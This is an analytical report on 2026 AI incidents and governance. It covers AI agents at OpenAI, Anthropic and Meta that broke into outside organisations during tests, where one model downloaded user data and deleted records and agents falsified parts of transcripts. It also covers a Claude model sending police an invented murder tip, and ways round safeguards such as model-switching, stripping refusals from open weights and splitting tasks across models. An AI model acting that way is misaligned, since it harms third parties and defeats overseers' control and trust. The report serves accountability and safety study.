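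But OpenAI set the dates for the review, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The dates excluded the warnings in May. The review could cover the alert on June 27, but not how well safeguards worked or OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers were also not asked to check OpenAI's report, which they didn't see before publication. Outsiders therefore have to rely almost entirely on OpenAI for the account of who knew what and why nobody stopped the tests. OpenAI says that outside advisers including CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, not acting as an independent reviewer.

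METR could not run the main model again because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except the review's general scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. For commercial reasons, OpenAI allowed the published review to include only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the original transcripts.

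*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists what was missing from OpenAI's own report. The report did not include the instructions staff had given the agents, or any code, although Hugging Face had published some code in its account of the attack on July 29. Forlini also lists the agents' messages as missing, but OpenAI quoted several in the blog post it published with the report. Leaving out code that might help attackers is reasonable. The gap in OpenAI's explanation of the June 27 decision is more serious. OpenAI writes that on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required, but does not say what they based this advice on.

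### Anthropic and Meta follow

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest dating from April. It contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By the time of publication, it had managed to reach two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so Anthropic's disclosure was more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's.

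Anthropic's first account came quickly but was partly wrong. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, because it had told them they had no internet access when they did. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The July account also said that Anthropic's newest model stopped after realising the target was real, but when Anthropic later reran parts of the test, the model usually carried on. Anthropic first reported that one model had extracted credentials and gained access to a database, and later added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

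All of these corrections were unfavourable to Anthropic, which makes them more credible. The company says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. That is a good reason to publish a preliminary account, but not to include an untested explanation that flatters the company.

The first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January. After finding it in August, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It agreed to give METR wide access to staff and transcripts, including records from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. These terms are considerably broader than OpenAI's.

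Meta's disclosure was much shorter. On August 5 a spokesperson confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. The model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to the statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta blamed its testing partner for the model's internet access. Anthropic's incidents also happened in an outside partner's test environment, but Anthropic wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible.

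### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less serious cases. Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, called the real-world impact minimal, and did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

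The Philadelphia police then identified themselves as one of them. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on random web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and describing a sighting it had made up. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports.

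The police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on the Wednesday before the report came out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Going by the dates, they learned of the tip after 81 days, closer to three months.

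Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts does not contradict this, because the company was looking for incidents as serious as the break-ins. But a company can report that it found nothing similar and still leave out many smaller incidents.

| Incident | From event to public notice | From discovery to public notice | Published detail | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8 to 10 days after the breach; about eight weeks after the first signs | One day after finding the link | Long technical report; no code or instructions to the agents | METR and Redwood Research, six days, limited dates and questions |
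| Anthropic: three incidents | Three to four months for the earliest | Six days | Account of each incident, later corrected; one transcript | METR, wide access, initially eight weeks |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | Seven to eight months | One to six weeks | Short description | Part of the same METR review |
| Meta: one incident | Unclear | Unclear | Short statement | None known |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 83 days | Unclear | Model, task and text of the tip; police force not named | None known |

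Where the dates are known, the companies took longer to discover an incident than to publish it once they knew about it. In these cases, a promise to report within days of discovery would have made little difference, and better monitoring would have made much more.

### What does silence from the others mean?

When KQED covered OpenAI's admission in July, it warned that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers could have had similar incidents despite their silence. Meta disclosed its incident about two weeks later.

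Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that has reported nothing had no incident, failed to detect one, or chose not to disclose it. Until July 23, Anthropic would have belonged in the second group. Some evidence suggests that smaller incidents are common. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of cases, across all major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. These cases don't show that every company has had a break-in like OpenAI's.

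How much silence tells us depends on how well a company looks and how readily it publishes. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a developer has had a serious incident. If it would detect half of such incidents and disclose half of those it detected, it would stay silent about 75% of them. Its silence should then lower our estimate only from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

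If the developer detected 90% of incidents and disclosed 90% of those, the same calculation would give about 16%. The figures are invented, but they show why a company's silence offers little reassurance when outsiders don't know how well it monitors its models. They also show why counting disclosed incidents is a bad way to rank developers. Anthropic's list, for example, is long partly because it searched so much.

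The Future of Life Institute's new incident indicator is fairer in this respect because it assesses how companies handle harm, not just how many cases are known.

### Does bad press punish candour?

An Anthropic model's false murder tip to Philadelphia police became international news, even though no investigator had read it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) opened with the criticism that Anthropic had taken two months to report it. If Anthropic had said nothing, the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder.

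A company that cared only about its reputation would disclose an incident if disclosure would do less damage than p × C, where p is the chance that someone else exposes the incident and C is the damage from being exposed. For OpenAI in July, p was close to 1 because Hugging Face was already investigating. For the false tip, p was close to 0, so fear of exposure can't easily explain why Anthropic published it, although the company may hope to benefit from a reputation for openness.

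Disclosure can also carry legal risks. In the week of OpenAI's report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. They were investigating the break-in, not punishing OpenAI for admitting it. Still, the company's lawyers will know that an admission that staff missed early signs could help someone suing it.

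Much of the criticism, however, concerned delay and missing detail. The Philadelphia police objected that Anthropic had been slow, and the executives quoted in July wanted OpenAI to say more. Such criticism encourages companies to disclose faster and more fully if they expect better treatment for doing so. Anthropic publicly praised OpenAI for publishing its account and urged other developers to search their own records.

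Bad press has not stopped the companies that began disclosing. OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, and Anthropic has promised regular reports with clear criteria for what it will include. But this evidence comes only from companies that chose to disclose, so any developer that saw the headlines and decided to keep quiet would be missing from it.

Outside reviewers also face pressure. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing this influence.

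The most harmful effect of bad press may be to discourage companies from looking for incidents at all. Searching millions of transcripts is expensive, and a developer that finds an incident must then either publish it or hide it. A developer that never searches can truthfully say it knows of no incidents.

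## Who inside a company can stop a release or report a danger?

People inside the company decide whether to search for incidents and whether a new model is safe enough to release. Developers describe their pre-release tests in some detail, but often don't make clear who makes the final decision. If test results look bad a few days before a planned launch, it matters a great deal who can postpone it.

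### Four routes to a release

The table shows how four developers decide whether to release a model. It uses evidence that the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026 and the July version of Anthropic's policy.

| Developer | Who writes the risk assessment | Who reviews it | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
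| Anthropic | Internal specialists | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must consent in one special case |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | An unnamed "governance function" | Nobody named |
| xAI (August 2025 framework) | Not specified | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |

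OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company, reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. It advises leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough, but leadership may reject its advice. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end leadership's right to do this. It's reasonable for leaders to make the decision because they would be accountable for a disastrous release, but they are also accountable for revenue. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, is a stronger check because it can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its reasoning about releases, but that promise doesn't require it to reveal when leaders overrode the advisory group.

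Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. The officer and the chief executive approve each risk report and any release plans that depend on it, and the board and the Trust hear about the decision afterwards.

The Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its power comes from a special class of shares. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), these shares let it elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. Once it has chosen most of the board, the Trust can indirectly replace the chief executive, but this process is too slow to stop a release that is only days away.

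The Trust can act faster through the powers it gained in April 2026 to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. They get the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. But the chief executive has already approved the report by then, and reports come out every three to six months, not with each model, so a review can embarrass Anthropic over a release more easily than prevent it.

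Anthropic needs the consent of its board and the Trust only when its case for going ahead depends largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes this requirement. The requirement is well chosen because every developer can make that argument, and it becomes more tempting as competition increases. However, the policy doesn't name anyone outside management to judge whether the case depends largely on marginal risk.

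Google DeepMind is harder to assess. An earlier version of its framework named three councils that could approve its response to a dangerous model. In version 3.1, from April 2026, the company refers only to the "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. Google may well have a careful internal process, but outsiders don't know who is responsible for it.

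In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals, but didn't name anyone to make that judgment. The Future of Life Institute concluded that no procedure linked a crossed threshold to a release decision. xAI has since replaced that framework, so this finding may be out of date.

Release procedures also don't cover every dangerous decision, such as whether to stop a test. OpenAI's on-call staff, who most needed the authority to stop a test, let one continue after the June 27 alert. OpenAI's later rule on pausing after serious alerts addresses this problem.

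### Risk officers and internal auditors

Banks separate the people who take risks from those who check the risks. Lending staff want to make loans, while a chief risk officer sets limits and can object directly to the board. Internal auditors later check whether staff kept to the limits, and they report to a board committee, not to the managers they audit. Airlines have safety managers and auditors for similar reasons, and a captain can refuse to take off even if the delay costs the company money.

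Few AI developers promise to have a dedicated executive risk officer. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' safety frameworks and found a median score of 0% on this measure, so at least seven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic documented a comparable position. On internal audit, seven of the twelve scored 0%.

Even at Anthropic, one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy, approves releases under it and receives reports that someone has broken it. A bank would normally divide these tasks. Anthropic partly makes up for this by letting staff report to another executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to a board member as well. It also pays an outside firm to check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether its decisions were right.

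The comparison with banks and airlines is unfair in some respects. Those industries developed their controls over decades, often after disasters and under legal pressure. A bank's auditors can also use accepted accounting rules, while no accepted standard exists for how well a model must resist misuse. The zeros reflect only what the companies wrote in their frameworks. Google and Meta have internal auditors for their accounts, and these may look at AI safety too.

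But the field's youth is a much better excuse for weak science than for weak governance. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic, but an auditor can still check whether the company finished its tests before the release and whether it tested the same version that it sold. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies can copy these checks from other industries. The European Union's Code of Practice already calls for signatories to assign someone to assure the board that their risk management works.

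### What whistleblowing policies promise

If the official decision-makers make a mistake, an employee may be the only person who knows. The Future of Life Institute rated the nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 criteria, scoring each from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows the overall scores and the scores on four of the criteria where companies differ most.

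| Company | Full policy public? | Overall | Anonymous two-way contact | Confirms receipt within seven days | Protects media disclosure as a last resort | Limits on gag clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
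| Alibaba | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three companies' scores are too close to rank them, but their policies differ. An Anthropic employee can stay anonymous and still answer an investigator's questions, which matters when a report is technical and initially incomplete. An OpenAI employee can expect an acknowledgement within a week and an update within 30 days. Google DeepMind got full marks for protecting an employee who goes to the press after other channels have failed, but that policy isn't public.

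Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its safety framework. Since February 2026, it has let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to Anthropic's log of changes. Anthropic has not published its broader policy on breaches of law and company rules. Meta describes its policy only in outline and was still writing its rules for reporting catastrophic risks when it answered the survey. It plans to send all such reports to its governance department and two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These two executives can also approve a model for release, so an employee who thought a release was reckless might be complaining to the person who had approved it.

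The policies also protect different people. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they protect former employees from retaliation, but OpenAI didn't tick that box. This omission matters because people often speak up only after they have left. OpenAI did list contractors, suppliers and academic partners. It also claimed to protect disclosures to outsiders broadly. The question included journalists, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

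Some of the zeros are harsh, such as Anthropic's for lacking a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, since complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer do reach a board member. Other zeros reflect weaknesses that all nine companies share. None scored anything for monitoring whether a whistleblower suffers retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for tracking how well its system works. By contrast, Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly statistics on their internal whistleblower reports.

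### What happened to people who spoke out

Meta's policy earned a reasonable score, but the reviewers found that the company's conduct undercut it. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, wrote a critical memoir about Meta, the company enforced the non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute was not about AI safety, but a Meta engineer considering going public about a dangerous model will probably give more weight to those fines than to the wording of the whistleblowing policy.

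OpenAI's best-known dispute was also over contracts. In 2024, former employees objected to clauses that discouraged criticism and could cost them their shares in the company, and a public campaign called for a "right to warn". OpenAI now says it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree. In January 2026, it fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination, and the order of events doesn't prove that her opposition played any part.

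Two cases against Google show why a complaint alone doesn't prove retaliation. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. In the other case, a sales employee claimed that Google had made her redundant for reporting a manager's misconduct. The manager did lose his job for gross misconduct, but a judge dismissed all her claims.

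The institute found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and none at Anthropic since the summer of 2025. This may mean that the companies treat critics well, or that hardly anyone has dared to criticise them. The institute adds that China has no legal framework to protect whistleblowers on AI safety. Few of the known cases at any company concern a dangerous model, so the cases are better evidence of how a company treats critics in general than of how it would handle a safety warning.

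### California's protection and its critics

A company can rewrite its own policies, but an employee can enforce a law in court. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

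An employee who suffers retaliation can seek damages, a court order and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts the employee's report from public records requests. Booth (2025) writes that many saw the law as a significant advance, after employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had complained about restrictive confidentiality agreements.

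Critics' first objection to SB 53 is that its whistleblower protections cover too few people. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that this leaves out consultants, external auditors and many of a company's own staff. An earlier draft covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them late in the process, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

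The other objection is that the law requires too much harm before it protects employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that many well-known insiders could have lost their jobs under these rules because they noticed a problem before it hurt anyone. Several early supporters of the bill regretted the changes. But the San Francisco Public Press article goes too far in suggesting that only deaths, injuries or the threat of catastrophe count. A covered employee can also report a breach of the law, so a safety researcher can report a company for skipping a test it promised in its framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

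California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities or to a superior. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law covers neither contractors nor warnings about dangers that are legal. If a product engineer outside the safety team reports that the company skipped a promised test, SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer, but the general law should, because skipping the test may be illegal. If the same engineer reports that a model is dangerous in a way that no law forbids, neither law protects the engineer. In both situations, a contractor who tests models for the company has no protection under either law.

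Extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and the rest of the staff would cover some of the people most likely to notice a problem. The argument for keeping the law narrow is that it deals only with catastrophic risks, and that a company can't run a secure laboratory if everyone with a grievance may reveal its secrets. But the protected reports go to authorities and superiors, not to newspapers, so wider coverage would create little extra risk of leaks.

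### Employees as a check on disclosure

Employees can sometimes compare a company's report with what happened, while outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to show them. When OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in, outside reviewers couldn't check who had seen the early warnings, but the staff who had seen them could.

Under its policy, Anthropic gives the complete version of each risk report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, it promised the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a fair reason, since each extra reader could leak it, but fewer people can now notice a misleading omission.

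Their number matters less than their willingness to speak. If each of 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of reporting a serious omission, the chance that at least one would do so would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If fear of retaliation reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the result would fall to about 18%. These figures are invented, and colleagues don't decide independently. A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. Anthropic promises to tell its board promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk, but says only that it "may" tell the public.

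## How can the least protected model undo the safeguards of the others?

A developer can protect only its own products, even if it tests its models carefully, acts on staff warnings and holds back a dangerous release. A person refused help by one model may get the same help from another. If many people do this, the least protected model largely determines how much harm they can do, and the other developers' safeguards mainly inconvenience honest users. How often this happens is much harder to find out than how it could happen.

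### Ways around a safeguard

The simplest way is for someone refused by one model to ask another. The clearest documented case is that of Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. When it investigated the attack, it first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Its team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and did in hours what would usually take days. A criminal could presumably switch just as easily. Nobody knows how many do, because a developer that refuses a request can't see what the person asks elsewhere.

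Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its protections. The model learned to refuse in training, so further training can undo that, and the filters a company runs around its hosted model don't come with the download. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have released the full weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant safeguards. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba have kept their latest flagships closed but have released the weights of other models. This shows that removal is possible, but not how many people do it to cause harm.

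Some developers let customers retrain, or fine-tune, a closed model on the developer's own platform. A shop might use this to teach a model about its products, but a customer could also try to train away the model's refusals. The risk is smaller than with open weights because the developer's filters stay on and the services cover mostly older or smaller models. In the institute's evidence from June 2026, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon, and OpenAI was closing its service and accepted no new users. Google offered it for several models, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone could use such a service to prepare a serious attack, but this is an inference from how the service works.

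An attacker can also split a harmful task between models so that the best protected one sees only a harmless part. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) describe giving the difficult but innocent steps to a well-protected frontier model and the easy but malicious steps to a weaker model that doesn't refuse them. A fraudster, for instance, could have the first model write a polished business letter and the second add the false demand for payment. The researchers studied both manual and automated ways of dividing tasks, and showed that attackers can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe by itself. Their experiments used models that are now old, and don't show how often real criminals work this way. Training the frontier model to refuse more reliably would not solve the problem, because it receives nothing that it should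 refuse.

Finally, a deployer may pick a weakly protected model without knowing it. A small company that builds a homework helper will probably compare models on price, speed and exam results, and may find no safety results to compare. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had no score for Meta's Muse Spark from any of the four sets of safety benchmarks it used. Even a deployer with every opportunity to check may not do so. X, the social network that xAI owned at the time, had built xAI's chatbot Grok into its platform. Yet none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). It is plausible, though not documented, that smaller deployers, who know less about their models than X did, are often just as careless.

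### What the weakest model does to the odds

Suppose that three equally capable models refuse 99%, 95% and 40% of harmful requests, so that they help with 1%, 5% and 60%. Someone who picks a model at random and asks once will get help with a probability of

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.60) / 3 = 22%.

If the models' refusals are independent of one another, someone who tries all three will get help with a probability of

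1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 62%.

The weakest model alone would bring the total to 60%, so the other two add little. If the second developer raised its model's refusal rate from 95% to 99%, the total would fall by less than two percentage points, to about 61%. Raising the weakest model's refusal rate from 40% to 95% would cut the total to about 11%.

Now suppose that the weakest model is also much less capable, and that only one in ten of its answers is good enough to be useful. It then gives useful help with 6% of requests instead of 60%. The chance from one random model drops to 4%, and the chance from trying all three becomes

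1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.94) ≈ 12%.

Here the two better protected models account for about half of the risk. If the second developer improved from 95% to 99%, the total would now fall by a third, from about 12% to 8%.

The value of one company's safeguards depends on how much better its model is than the unprotected alternatives. Many image models can put a woman in a photograph into a bikini, so a refusal by the best of them achieves little if another complies. Far fewer models can find unknown flaws in a modern browser, so a refusal by one of those may end the attempt. An attacker can weaken this protection by splitting the task and using the stronger model for the difficult parts.

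The example also understates the risk for all three developers because it assumes each person asks only once. Repeated attempts would raise all of these chances.

### How much do refusals differ?

Real refusal rates are less tidy. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute collected independent benchmark results for the companies' leading models. HarmBench, part of a set of safety tests run by Stanford, measures resistance to jailbreaks. Stanford's AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, using 5,694 tests in 314 risk categories. The table gives AIR-Bench results for the group of risks that includes cyberattacks. The last two columns come from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. One covers hazardous virology questions that experts thought a model should refuse, and the other covers how well a model acting as an agent resists malicious users and hidden instructions.

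| Model | HarmBench (1 is best) | AIR-Bench, system and operational risks refused | Hazardous virology questions refused | Attacks on agents (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 75% | 58% | 44.5 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 89% | 16% | 41.5 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 81% | Under 1% | 68.0 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 78% | 56% | 90.1 |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 94% | 2% | 75.8 |
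| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.99 | 78% | Under 1% | No score |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 0.68 | 70% | 0% | 90.9 |
| Mistral, Large 3 | 0.47 | 21% | 0% | 90.9 |

The institute's evidence describes the original virology figure as a refusal rate but includes it in an average in which lower is better. That average makes sense only if the figure is the share of questions that a model did not refuse, so the table's virology column shows 100 minus that figure.

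Mistral's model is the weakest or tied for weakest in every column. This may be partly deliberate, since the company argues that business customers can build in the controls they need. The ranking of the other models changes with the subject. Grok refused hazardous virology questions almost as often as Claude did, but was among the worst at resisting attacks on agents. GPT-5.5 resisted jailbreaks very well, but answered 84% of the virology questions. An attacker needs only a model that is weak on the subject in question.

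The virology results also suggest that even leading developers' models fail to refuse many dangerous requests. No model refused even 60% of these questions, and five of the eight refused almost none. One of the institute's reviewers complained that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. On this test, the criticism holds for most companies but not for Anthropic or xAI. Refusing more questions would also turn away legitimate researchers.

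Someone who took the kinds of request in the AIR-Bench column to one of the eight models at random would get help about 27% of the time. Someone who tried all eight would get help about 95% of the time if refusals were independent, and 79% of the time if Mistral's model answered everything that any of the others answered. Without Mistral, the chance would be 78% if refusals were independent and 30% if DeepSeek's model answered everything that any of the remaining models did. Better protection at Mistral would therefore lower these chances a good deal, but a person who tries seven moderately protected models can still have a good chance of getting help.

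These odds count any answer as help, even a poor one. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April, although it released V4 soon afterwards.

A refusal rate means less for an open-weight model, because refusals protect only against people who don't modify the model. Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.1 refused 94% of the requests in the AIR-Bench column, the most of any model. It also had the lowest score, 0.46, on a test of whether a model can be helpful and harmless at the same time, so it may be refusing harmless requests too.

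Company averages on these benchmarks can mislead. Mistral averaged 0.67 across the five Stanford safety tests, partly because it scored 0.14 on a test of social discrimination, which has little to do with cyberattacks or weapons. Google scored zero on the same test, but its published average of 0.87 is correct only if that zero is left out. On another benchmark, TrustLLM, all eight models have safety scores between 0.50 and 0.69, so a reader who saw only those scores would think the models fairly similar.

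In FAR.AI's attack tests, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, which matches the last column of the table. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the table is better evidence of large differences between developers than of who is ahead in December.

### The images that Grok's rivals refused to make

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly from its X account. Interest surged on December 31, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

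Estimates of how many were sexualised depend on the definition. The New York Times had two AI models sort 525,000 of the images and checked some of the results by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, estimated 65%, or about three million, from a random sample of 20,000, but it also counted men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing.

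The center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the estimate as a minimum. The center also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and not all of these would necessarily be illegal, though neither these doubts nor the sampling error change the scale of what happened.

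X responded on January 8 by limiting image generation to users who paid for certain features, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothes for any user. Grok then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Conger and colleagues found that the new limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

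Reuters tested the new limits by having nine reporters give Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and ask for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In late January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance in samples this small, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. Given the same or nearly the same requests, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused them all.

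This is the best direct comparison of safeguards in the case, because the testers gave all four models the same requests. None of the requests asked for full nudity or explicit sex, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have refused those. But the other three companies' refusals did very little to protect the women in the photographs while Grok was available.

Regulators responded much more slowly than the images spread. In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada announced that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). It also judged their later improvements insufficient. The companies disagreed, saying they had removed illegal content and limited how people could use Grok. The commissioner recommended that X suspend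 Grok until it had comprehensive privacy safeguards, but has no power to enforce this, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated in mid-October, shows that the regulator had by then narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had still reached no finding. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But it can't investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that kind of generation, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. Ofcom therefore also couldn't police private use of Grok outside X, which the January limits had left largely open.

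The European Commission announced its own investigation on January 26. It was still undecided in early December, when a separate EU ban on such image tools began to apply. Vergnolle argues that Europe might do better to enforce its existing rules. X had called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one of its risk reports. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

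### Does misuse really move?

The Grok case often serves as a good example of weak protection, but it is poor evidence that people moved to Grok from better protected models. Nobody has counted how many users first tried ChatGPT and were refused. Many had probably never thought of making such a picture until they saw others do it on X.

Tools for making sexualised pictures of real people had also existed for years. One of the largest forums for such material, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos on a forum and images on X aren't directly comparable, but the difference in scale is enormous. It suggests that many people who wanted such pictures had not been willing to look for a specialised website before Grok offered them on X.

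The reaction to the payment rule supports the same conclusion. Anyone who objected to paying could have used one of the older tools, and some may have. But people acting on impulse or joining in a joke often give up when something becomes a little harder. For them, a refusal by a popular model prevents harm even though a less protected model exists.

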